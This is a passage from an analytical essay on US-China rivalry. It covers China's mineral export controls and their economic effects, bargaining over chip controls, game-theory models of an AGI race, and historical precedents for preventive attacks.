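Prices rose well before the ban. Raw gallium in China cost $240 a kilogram in June 2023, just before China introduced export licences, and $420 by October 2024, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2025). Exporters had to show that each shipment had a committed use, so foreign buyers struggled to rebuild their stocks. Germanium's price rose more, from an average of $1,392 a kilogram in Europe in 2023 to $4,100 in 2025, Tolcin reports, and it reached $5,380 in October 2025. European buyers paid these prices even though China had banned sales only to the United States.

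Chinese exports of germanium metal also fell almost everywhere. The total went from 36,656 kilograms in the first nine months of 2023 to 7,520 in the same months of 2025, a drop of about 80 per cent. Buyers may have stocked up in 2023 before the licences began, which would exaggerate the fall. Russia was the largest customer in 2025, with 28 per cent of the exports.

American imports of germanium metal fell by two-thirds in 2025, from 21,000 kilograms to 7,000, which Tolcin attributes to the ban. Imports of germanium dioxide, which mostly comes from Belgium and Canada, rose by 6,000 kilograms, so combined imports fell by closer to a quarter. Tolcin thinks Americans bought the extra dioxide mainly because they feared tariffs on Canadian goods. If so, a different part of Trump's trade policy unintentionally softened the effect of the Chinese ban.

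American imports of gallium, by contrast, more than doubled in the year of the ban, from 11,000 to an estimated 25,000 kilograms, at prices about 30 per cent higher. Schnebele gives no reason for the increase. Japan and Russia, the only other producers of raw gallium that year, made about 9,000 kilograms between them, so they can't have supplied all of it. The rest must have been old stocks, metal recovered from scrap, Chinese gallium that came through third countries, or direct sales after China lifted the ban in November. Traders had good reason to use the third-country route, even though China had threatened to punish anyone, of any nationality, who passed its minerals on to Americans. Reuters reported in July 2025 that American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico had surged after the ban, though neither country is a large producer.

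American factories consumed about 19,000 kilograms of gallium in 2025, much as in other years, and their own stocks barely changed, so someone else was presumably stockpiling the extra gallium. The ban raised costs, but it didn't cut American users off.

Before the ban, *Quantifying potential effects of China's gallium and germanium export restrictions* (Nassar, Shojaeddini and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a complete halt to Chinese exports of both metals would reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion, with a plausible range of $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion. The estimated loss was $3.1 billion for gallium alone and $0.4 billion for germanium. Most of the loss would come from chips that factories could no longer make, and much less from higher metal prices (Metal Tech News, 2024). Nassar told the outlet that the model covers near-term effects, and that new mines or substitute materials usually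 take far longer to develop. The model does allow for suppliers in other countries adjusting to the shortage.

The real ban was milder than the one in the model because China kept licensing sales to other countries and some metal still reached the United States. The true loss was therefore probably below the central estimate, which is itself only about 0.01 per cent of the American economy. The estimate leaves out the military harm of doing without a part that has no substitute, and that harm may have mattered most to both governments.

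The rare-earth licences did far more visible damage. Ford shut its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week in May 2025 because it was short of magnets, and Suzuki stopped production of its Swift in Japan. European parts makers closed some production lines too. None of these was an AI company. China had required licences for exports to every country, so companies in countries that had no part in Trump's tariffs suffered along with American ones.

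Official price and import data barely show any of this. The price of terbium oxide rose by about a quarter in 2025 but was still half its 2022 level, while dysprosium oxide became slightly cheaper. American imports of heavy rare-earth compounds and metals rose from 74 to 100 tonnes. But Johnston's prices are from the exporting port, and a buyer whose supplier has no licence can't get dysprosium there at any price. The import figures also exclude the metals in finished magnets, the product Ford lacked. Annual totals can also look normal even if a carmaker runs out of magnets within six weeks, as long as supply recovers by December.

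### Whether retaliation changed American policy

The gallium and germanium licences China announced in 2023, whether or not it meant them as a warning, don't seem to have deterred Washington. The United States widened its chip controls fifteen weeks after the announcement and tightened them again in December 2024 and January 2025.

China's rare-earth controls worked much better. In May 2025 the two governments agreed in Geneva to cut their tariffs, and China promised to suspend its other countermeasures. American officials soon complained that rare-earth licences were arriving too slowly. Chinese officials were angry about new American guidance warning companies everywhere against using Huawei's AI chips. Washington then stopped sales of chip-design software and jet-engine parts to China. In London that June, China agreed to speed up the licences, and the United States afterwards lifted the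 restrictions on those sales.

The H20 came back on sale in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the administration had made it part of the agreement on magnets, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described it as a bargaining counter. But in June Bessent had told Congress that the administration was not exchanging chips for rare earths. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had also been lobbying hard and met Trump shortly before the decision, and several of Trump's advisers wanted to sell to China anyway. Officials criticised for selling chips to a rival also have some reason to say they got magnets in return. Rare earths probably made the H20 decision easier and quicker, but nobody outside the administration can tell whether they were necessary.

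Beijing's reaction suggests that it wanted something else more than the H20. Within weeks, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. That August, the Financial Times reported that Chinese negotiators were asking for looser export controls on high-bandwidth memory, which China needs to make its own AI chips.

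The case that retaliation produced the H200 decision is weaker. Trump announced it in December 2025, more than five weeks after the truce and after China had suspended the October package. He may have been rewarding Beijing or protecting the truce, but he had said for months that he wanted the world to run on American technology, and Nvidia wanted the sales. China limited purchases of the H200 as well, turning down the concession that its mineral controls had supposedly won.

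China's clearest success was the suspension of the affiliates rule. The Commerce Department published the rule on 30 September 2025, China responded with mineral controls on 9 October, and the department had suspended the rule by 10 November. No other change in American policy has followed a Chinese mineral control so closely. The suspensions of the rule and of China's controls have matching end dates, which shows that both governments treat them as a pair.

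Mineral retaliation has protected China against some new restrictions, but it has not removed the old ones. In sixteen months of bargaining, from the Geneva talks to those of September 2026, China got the United States to withdraw or postpone recent measures, and possibly to allow sales of some older chips. The United States kept the equipment controls that have been central to its policy since 2022. In November 2026, while the truce was still in effect, it also tightened the rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies abroad.

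### Escalation that stopped at a deal

Foreign Affairs described a spiral in which harsher American controls would push a cornered China to look for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. The trade record from July 2023 to October 2025 looked much like the first half of that prediction. China first required export licences for two minor metals, then banned some mineral exports to one country, then required licences for metals that car factories need, and finally claimed the authority to regulate goods made abroad. The day after that claim, Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff and controls on critical software.

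Trump and Xi reached a deal three weeks later. The April 2025 confrontation had lasted less than six weeks before the Geneva agreement, and the dispute that began in late May was over by mid-June. In these disputes, each government seems to have understood that the other was bargaining for better terms, and both stopped escalating once they had a settlement. In a pure spiral, each would have read the other's defensive steps as aggression and responded with something worse. The tools suited bargaining because officials can quickly grant a delayed licence or reinstate a suspended rule.

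China's behaviour in 2026 fits bargaining even better. On 8 June the Pentagon added companies to its list of Chinese firms that it says work with China's military. Beijing waited two weeks, then restricted exports to ten American companies and barred 46 from government procurement (Seth, 2026, *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?*). It did not bring back the October package. Kok (2026) is headlined *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in 'calibrated' response*, and Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* describes the listing as largely symbolic for China's magnet exports.

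When the United States tightened its chip rules on November 16, China's foreign ministry called them coercion and promised necessary measures, Xinhua reports in *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But a week later it extended the suspension of the gallium and germanium ban. It had imposed that ban in December 2024, responding to new chip rules within a day.

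Trump and Xi had met in between but left disputes open, including those over AI chips and export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Beijing may be waiting until January to respond. Scott Kennedy of CSIS expects the two governments could negotiate up to the deadline. With two-month extensions, each side can threaten to let the truce lapse several times a year, and companies can't rely on the truce when they plan.

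A deeper weakness is that both sides are trying to escape the dependence that makes them careful. In 2025 the US defence department lent MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine in California, $150 million to build a plant to separate heavy rare earths. It also gave another company $29.9 million to recover gallium from industrial waste in Louisiana. China is building its own chip industry. The ten firms that China listed in June 2026 included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which is trying to build a supply chain outside China. Shanghai Metals Market expects higher costs and delays for such projects. So China may have intended the listing to prolong American dependence, even though it hardly affected current trade.

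If American plants succeed, China will lose its best means of resisting new chip controls. That prospect gives Beijing some reason to use its mineral controls early, though it could just as well trade them for concessions while they still have value, as it has mostly done so far.

In this record, neither government went beyond trade measures to sabotage or force. They did a lot of economic damage to each other and to bystanders, then found a way to limit it. That counts against the strong version of the critics' case, in which each round of denial leads to a worse one. It supports a weaker version, since chip controls provoked some of the retaliation and are now the most likely thing to end the truce.

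### China's draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Under the draft, a Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers overseas. It could still serve foreign customers through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get a simpler licence. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Until officials settle the final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future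 of Chinese AI* (2026).

The draft makes little sense as retaliation. American companies depend on Chinese dysprosium, but they have the strongest AI models and wouldn't miss most of what the list withholds. The closest provocation was the American accusation, in an advisory of 8 September, that six Chinese companies had copied American models on an industrial scale. China can't punish the United States for that by withholding its own models. More likely, Beijing has decided that some of its AI is worth guarding. The Biden administration reached the same conclusion about some American models when it put controls on their weights in January 2025.

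Rendall and colleagues found it reassuring that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race were absent. The draft weakens that reassurance a little, but it is still mild. A government that believed the first country to reach AGI would dominate the rest would hardly make it easier to give its models away, as the draft does.

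## Game theory: how belief in a decisive prize changes the choice to race

The critics' case depends on the claim that belief in a decisive prize changes what governments do, and evidence from speeches and export rules can't isolate that effect. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can isolate it in theory. In a model from RAND, an American think tank, two governments can have good reason to be careful if they think the loser will do fairly well, but they will race if they think the loser will get very little, even though the technology is no more dangerous.

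### Two countries and one choice

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose whether to develop AI at a baseline pace or accelerate by spending less on reducing risk. In the model, both choose at the same time, and exactly one of them builds AGI first.

In Abraham and colleagues' model, the first country to build AGI gets a payoff of A. The other gets B, which is above zero because it can still use AGI once AGI exists. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives, where c covers misuse of AI, loss of control over it, and instability between great powers.

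| One country's expected payoff | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| It stays cautious | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| It accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Against a cautious rival, a country that accelerates raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. That extra chance is worth the difference between winning and losing, so accelerating pays when

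(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

A country should always accelerate if its rival does. It incurs the loss c either way, and accelerating at least restores its even chance of winning. This result assumes that one reckless country is exactly as dangerous as two. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that governments might choose differently if a second racer made catastrophe more likely.

When the condition holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each accelerates regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both end up worse off by c than if both had been careful. When c is larger than the left-hand side, they are in a coordination game, where mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable. Both prefer mutual caution, but each will be cautious only if it expects the other to be.

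### An example in which only the loser's payoff changes

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Winning is worth 100, a risky AGI lowers payoffs by 10, and a cautious country facing an accelerating one has a 30 per cent chance of coming first. The columns differ only in what the loser gets.

| One country's expected payoff | Loser gets 60 | Loser gets 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 80 | 60 |
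| It accelerates, rival is cautious | 78 | 66 |
| Both accelerate | 70 | 50 |
| It is cautious, rival accelerates | 62 | 34 |

If the loser gets 60, a country with a cautious rival does better by staying cautious (80 rather than 78). If the loser gets only 20, the country does better by accelerating (66 rather than 60). The same is true for its rival, so both accelerate and get 50 each, when they could have had 60 each by staying cautious. Accelerating against a cautious rival becomes the better choice once the loser's payoff falls below 50.

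Belief in a big prize does harm even above that line. In the left-hand column, a government that is cautious while its rival races gets 62, when it could have got 70 by racing too. Caution is therefore the better choice only if the government is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will also be cautious. If the loser got 80, the government would need to be only 40 per cent sure. Abraham and colleagues don't calculate this threshold, but it follows from their payoffs and equals (0.5 − x)(A − B) divided by c.

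Race rhetoric can therefore help start a race in two ways. A president who says that the country that wins in AI will win overall may persuade foreign leaders that the loser will get little. He also gives them a reason to expect his country to speed up its AI development, and that expectation can start a race even if they think the prize is modest.

### Repeated choices and AGI's arrival date

Governments revise their plans every year, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose in repeated rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the game ends when it arrives. Until then, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress. Each gets C if both are cautious and D if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets F and the cautious country gets E.

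Suppose first that each country picks a pace and keeps to it. Mutual caution is then stable if

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

The left side is the temptation to race for AGI, weighted more heavily the sooner AGI is likely to arrive. The right side is how much more a country earns per round, before AGI arrives, from shared caution than from racing ahead alone. In the example where the loser gets 20, the temptation is 6 points. If AGI will take two rounds on average, a country must earn over 6 points more per round from shared caution than from racing. If AGI will take ten rounds on average, about two-thirds of a point more per round is enough.

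Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. But in a prisoner's dilemma with fixed strategies, a low chance of AGI soon helps only if caution also has a higher payoff than racing in the meantime. Racing may have the higher payoff, because a country whose companies release better products sooner will often earn more from them. Two governments could then race for ordinary profits even if AGI were decades away.

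Countries that can respond to each other have better prospects. Each might stay cautious but threaten to accelerate for good if the other accelerates, which game theorists call a grim trigger. If ordinary returns are the same at either pace, the threat works if c is greater than (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B). In the example with a loser's payoff of 20, it works unless AGI has more than a 62.5 per cent chance of arriving in the current round. The country that accelerates first gets a head start for one round, after which both countries race and share the danger.

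A round is roughly the time it takes to detect cheating and respond. If that takes a month, the threat of a response could restrain two governments that both believe in a decisive prize. If it takes three years and AGI is two years away, the threat is probably useless. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan models a US–China pause and finds that an agreement between equally capable countries holds only if a country that broke it would need a long lead before its advantage became decisive. In the model, cheaper monitoring and faster responses make cooperation last longer.

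Abraham and colleagues assume that p stays the same whatever the countries do, which makes all these results look more favorable than they should. Under this assumption, accelerating changes who builds AGI but not when. If racing also brought AGI closer, a country that cheated would leave its rival less time to respond.

### Enmity and the country that is behind

Economists and philosophers were modelling AI races well before US policymakers took up the idea. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that can each give up some safety for speed. A key variable is enmity, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) defines as how bad a competitor considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. A team with zero enmity is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, while a team with an enmity of one considers losing as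 bad as the disaster.

Enmity measures the same thing as RAND's A − B, but on a different scale. An American official who thinks China's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe that kills everyone has an enmity of one and will accept almost any risk to avoid losing. Armstrong and colleagues found that greater enmity and more teams could both make disaster more likely, especially when taking risks helps a team more than skill does.

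They also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about each other. This may not count against inspections, because each team in their model chooses only once and so can't respond when another slows down. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that keep advancing until they decide to stop. The firms share a risk of disaster that depends on how far the leader has gone. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the risk eventually outweighs the profit from going on, both stop. If they find out slowly enough, they may race until disaster is certain. A government could therefore become more reckless if it learns that its rival is close behind, but more careful if it learns that its rival has stopped.

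Fudenberg and Koh note that their model of competing firms may also apply to the United States and China. In one version, each firm suspects that the other will never stop, whatever the danger. When that suspicion is strong enough, both firms always race to disaster, even though two sensible firms would rather stop together. With moderate trust, they may either stop or race to disaster, and faster detection can make things worse because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. American hawks who insist that China would never honour a slowdown express this kind of suspicion, which could sustain a race even if neither side exaggerates the prize.

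Chip controls are meant to keep the United States ahead, so it matters how a lead affects each side's choices. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either pause or race to superintelligence, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if they race. Their formulas imply that a mutual pause between equals who are fairly sure superintelligence is possible is stable if losing control would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. This threshold assumes that the winner takes everything. It falls to about 0.8 if the winner's advantage is only 70 per cent as large.

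A lead makes the front-runner more willing to pause, because it will probably win anyway, but makes the other country less willing, because a pause would lock in its likely defeat. Aschenbrenner argues that a comfortable lead gives America time for safety. In this model, he is right about the leader but overlooks the country behind, which would be China if chip controls were effective. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence, but readers can check the algebra themselves.

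A little experimental evidence supports the same effect. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who fell behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponents' latest moves. Players in an experiment have far less to lose than a head of government, so this shows only that ordinary people feel this temptation.

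### Does the race defeat itself?

Abraham and colleagues set the prize and the danger separately. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that separating them is inconsistent. They grant the two assumptions behind a race to superintelligence: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. But they argue that each assumption makes racing more dangerous.

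The first danger is war. Katzke and Futerman, like Triolo, think a threatened rival might attack data centres, and they add that it might keep the attack limited in the hope of avoiding nuclear retaliation. The United States could avoid this if China failed to grasp what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no Chinese race to fear. The United States could also try to hide the project, though even the Manhattan Project leaked. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but it would expect that only if the race were so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

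A state that avoided war could still lose control of the superintelligence it had built. To be decisive, the system would probably have to improve very quickly, because gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. But the faster it improved, the less time the state would have to develop methods of control. Even if those methods worked, the few people in charge of the system would have decisive power over their fellow citizens, and an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

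In RAND's terms, Katzke and Futerman are saying that a belief that lowers B should also raise c. In the worked example, the countries race when the loser gets 20 because c stays at 10. If the same belief pushed c above 16, the countries would return to a coordination game. Katzke and Futerman call this game a trust dilemma and argue that imperfect verification could be enough, since both sides would have so much to lose from racing.

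Katzke and Futerman's argument is a strong reply to anyone who wants to race because superintelligence would overpower nuclear-armed states. It is much weaker against Sacks, who defined winning as market share. Katzke and Futerman also distinguish a race to superintelligence from keeping a general technological lead, so someone could accept their argument and still support chip controls.

Katzke and Futerman's optimism about trust is harder to justify. How much confidence a government needs in its rival before it chooses caution depends on the ratio of the temptation to the danger. Belief in a decisive prize increases both, so trust gets easier only if the danger grows faster than the temptation. In their own example, an American government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. That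 government will build if it thinks Chinese dominance is as bad as extinction.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, argues that fear of losing can never create a prisoner's dilemma if both sides are able to stop, because neither can lose to a superintelligence that nobody builds. On this argument, a country whose rival has paused should compare only the value of winning with the risk of losing control. If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a pause becomes stable once the chance of losing control exceeds 10 per cent. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) also doubts that going fast is clearly good, even for a selfish player.

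Abraham and colleagues get a different answer because someone always builds AGI in their model, so one country loses even if both are cautious. The disagreement is about whether stopping is possible. A government that thinks AGI is coming whatever it does has much more reason to fear second place. If stopping is possible, fear of losing still matters because it raises the trust needed for a pause, and the post acknowledges that verification and assurance are the hard part.

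### Countries that disagree, and companies that race

Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same prize and the same risks, but the governments' public statements suggest that they don't. Suppose, in the worked example, that Washington thinks the loser gets 20 and Beijing thinks the loser gets 60. Washington then accelerates no matter what China does. Beijing would have preferred mutual caution, but once it expects America to accelerate, it gets 70 by following and only 62 by holding back. In this case, one government's belief in a decisive prize is enough to start the race, which Rendall and colleagues fear could happen.

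Yet China's limits on purchases of American chips suggest that it isn't racing in response. Its leaders may think that coming second is nearly as good as coming first, or even better. Abraham and colleagues mention this possibility, and if B is at least as large as A, a country gains nothing by answering a racer. If six Chinese companies have copied American models on the scale that US agencies allege, staying close behind may seem to bring good results for little effort.

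Neither country is a single player. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' pace, but the US government has mostly let American companies set their own. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, argues that the accord won't slow them, because each still gains as much from going faster. A US–China agreement would have the same weakness unless both governments bound their own companies. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, though Roussel and colleagues reply that very few places have the computing power and talent to compete.

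These companies and governments may also be racing toward different goals. Abraham and colleagues combine the gains from building AGI with the gains from spreading it through an economy, but note that the two countries may value them differently. Roussel and colleagues end their game when one state builds superintelligence, but concede that the loser might continue and build its own. If the benefits arrive gradually and the country that finishes second still gets most of them, no single moment decides the contest, and there is little reason to race desperately.

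### Sabotage, war and unmeasured numbers

In most of these models, players choose between going faster and going slower. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, adds the option of hostile acts. When the United States and China choose only once, cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing course alone. Root then adds repeated play, the option of striking first, and "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough. Each makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation can appear only when Root adds dangers that build up and threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI that escapes control.

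Root begins with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side by definition does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. The conclusion that sabotage is rational therefore follows from the assumed payoffs, and it isn't evidence that American and Chinese leaders face such payoffs. Repeating the game also makes matters worse in Root's model, whereas it can support caution in Abraham and colleagues' model. The difference presumably comes from what countries can do to each other between rounds, since waiting is riskier when a rival might cripple your laboratories than when it can only speed up.

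Abraham and colleagues' model can't be used to estimate how likely war is, because they include great-power instability in c from the start. Governments in the model also can't attack each other or offer concessions to avert an attack, the options that bargaining theories of preventive war compare. Katzke and Futerman explain why a threatened state might strike, but they don't estimate how likely that is.

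Nobody has measured A, B, c or x, and small changes in them can reverse the answer. In the worked example with a loser's payoff of 20, raising the cautious country's chance of coming first from 30 to 40 per cent turns the prisoner's dilemma back into a coordination game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that readers should take only the order of the payoffs in such tables seriously. They object to racing partly because it makes the other side more likely to race, an effect that a table with fixed expectations can't capture.

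More elaborate models have the same problem. In Gan's model, three racing companies go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the competition to match the scenario's speed. Under a common rule, Gan calculates, the companies would take 69 months, with a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan attributes about two-thirds of the difference in risk to competition for the prize, but that share falls to 44 per cent when Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75.

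A few beliefs matter across the models, such as how badly the loser will fare, whether the rival would stop, and how soon anyone would notice if it didn't. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that beliefs about danger can matter just as much. In their model, two firms race forever if the risk of shared disaster is low, restrain themselves if it is high, and may do either in between. Restraint is harder if firms can hide what they have built until they release it. A government that believed Trump's claims that there is no second place and that the existential threat is a hoax would race in nearly all of these models.

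## Historical comparison: do states attack to stop a rival's decisive advantage?

The racing models can't show how likely one government is to attack another. Bargaining theories try to explain why states attack. War destroys things that both sides want, so some settlement should always leave both better off than fighting. A large expected shift in power is one of the few things that can prevent such a settlement. States have attacked for that reason, but no nuclear power has yet attacked another for it.

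### Why a deal can fail

James Fearon set out the problem in a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, and another political scientist, Robert Powell, developed it in 2006. Suppose a declining state and a rising state dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. Today the declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning, so fighting is worth 50 to it. The rising state has a 40 per cent chance, so fighting is worth 30 to it. Any split that gives the declining state more than 50 and the rising state more than 30 is better for both than war.

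Now suppose that in three years the declining state's chance of winning will be only 20 per cent. Fighting will then be worth 10 to it, and the rising state will have no reason to offer more. The rising state would promise 50 today to avoid a war, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is stronger. The declining state therefore attacks, because fighting now is worth 50 to it and waiting is worth only 10.

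Neither side in this example has misjudged the other. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls Powell's work a canonical example of how bargaining can fail even between fully informed states. The size and speed of the decline both matter, because the rising state could compensate for a small or slow decline with concessions along the way. Dale Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that the usual aggressor is a state that is still militarily strong but expects to decline steeply.

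Nuclear weapons raise the cost of fighting, which changes the sums. In this table the numbers are again illustrative.

| What the declining state expects | Attack now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| War costs it 10 | 50 | 10 |
| War costs it 70 | −10 | 0 |
| War costs it 70, and waiting ends in its destruction | −10 | −100 |

When war would be very destructive, the declining state does better to wait, even if waiting means losing the whole prize. It attacks only if it thinks waiting would be far worse than an ordinary defeat. A government that believes AGI will let its rival dominate everyone for good is in the bottom row. But even that government gains nothing by attacking if the war would destroy it too, so it would attack only if it also believed it could keep the war limited.

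### Japan's oil, China's bomb and the missile gap

In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets. Within weeks the freeze had become an oil embargo. Some historians think President Roosevelt meant to let some oil through, but the officials who handled the licences stopped it. Japan bought about 80 per cent of its oil from America and had enough in stock to last two years at most. To get the oil back, it would have had to give up its conquests in China.

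Japanese planners also expected their navy to fall from about 70 per cent of the American navy's strength to about 30 per cent by 1944. Many of Japan's leaders doubted that they could win a long war. They attacked in December anyway because they expected their position to get worse.

Japan's decision to attack in 1941 is the best precedent for critics of the chip controls. American officials had hoped that an oil embargo would restrain Japan, but it pushed Japan to act before its oil ran out. China is under less pressure, because its data centres can run for years on the chips they have and it can make some of its own. Japan was desperate to buy American oil, while Beijing has limited its companies' purchases of American chips. Japan was also already fighting a war of conquest, and its opponent had no nuclear weapons. The 1941 case shows that denying a state a key resource can lead it to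 attack against the odds, but China's behaviour so far doesn't suggest that it sees itself in Japan's position.

American officials considered a preventive attack on China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as China prepared to test an atomic bomb. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the programme or accept American action. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, showed no interest. Officials in Washington also studied air strikes and sabotage. In 1964 a State Department study concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks. President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its bomb a month later.

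US officials knew that China was building a bomb and roughly where, and China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. In those respects, an attack would have been easier than an attack on an American or Chinese AI programme would be now. The Johnson administration held back partly because it decided that the bomb was not decisive. Had officials believed that a Chinese bomb would let Beijing dominate the United States permanently, the same study would probably have reached a different conclusion.

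Even so, American intelligence analysts expected China to test a plutonium bomb, and it tested a uranium one, so strikes on the suspected plutonium works would have missed the plant that made the fuel. A government looking for the training run that will produce AGI would have a harder job, since it would have to judge what a building full of computers is doing.

In August 1969, after border clashes with China, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet strike on Chinese nuclear sites. China had a few nuclear weapons by then, and the Soviet Union did not attack. The states whose nuclear sites have been bombed, such as Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

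The missile gap was a false belief that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range missiles. After Sputnik's launch in 1957, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and Kennedy campaigned on the supposed gap in 1960. Satellite photographs then helped to show that the Soviet Union had very few. By September 1961 the official estimate was 10 to 25 launchers, which was still too high.

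When Americans thought they were behind the Soviet Union in missiles, their government built more instead of attacking, and it kept building after it learned that it was ahead. In October 1961 an American official publicly described the size of the American lead. A year later Khrushchev had missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage at home. Fear of a Soviet lead that didn't exist had helped to produce an American one, which helped to bring about the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. The parallel with AI is fairly close, because American companies and officials have also had reasons to exaggerate a rival's progress. One difference is that satellites can count missile launchers but can't measure the ability of a model inside a data centre.

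Three famous cases are useful mainly for showing what made leaders willing to attack or hold back. We can't estimate from them how often states attack, because historians remember the shifts in power that led to wars or near-wars and forget many that didn't.

### Who would attack, the leader or the country behind?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory of preventive war to AGI. Their study for RAND leaves aside whether AGI is technically near and asks what would follow politically if progress continued. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in the finished version:

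- the shift in power that leaders expect, including how fast it will come and how long it will last;
- how well different kinds of attack would work;
- what those attacks would cost;
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger.

Japan's leaders in 1941 expected a large and fast decline and thought conflict was coming anyway. Johnson's advisers in 1964 expected a small shift and serious political consequences. The variables therefore fit both decisions, but any framework with four broad variables could probably fit two cases chosen in hindsight.

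After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash judged that war was unlikely in absolute terms, but that a country was more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. The abstract of the finished version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same two conclusions, but its comparison is about "preventive attacks" instead of preventive war, so it could include limited strikes.

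The four variables suggest why a monopolist might be more likely to attack than a country trying to stop a rival's AGI. A monopolist already has AGI, so it knows that AGI works and what it is worth, and may be able to use it in the attack. A country trying to stop a rival's AGI would be taking an enormous risk over something that doesn't exist yet, against an opponent that may be about to become stronger.

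This ranking raises problems for both sides of the argument over chip controls. Triolo worries mainly about a government that thinks it is losing. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the greater danger comes from a winner that wants to keep its monopoly, and chip controls are meant to make the United States the winner. But the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it. Several prominent Americans favored such an attack, and President Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950. However, the United States had few bombs in the late 1940s, and the Soviet army could have overrun western Europe. A country with AGI might feel less constrained.

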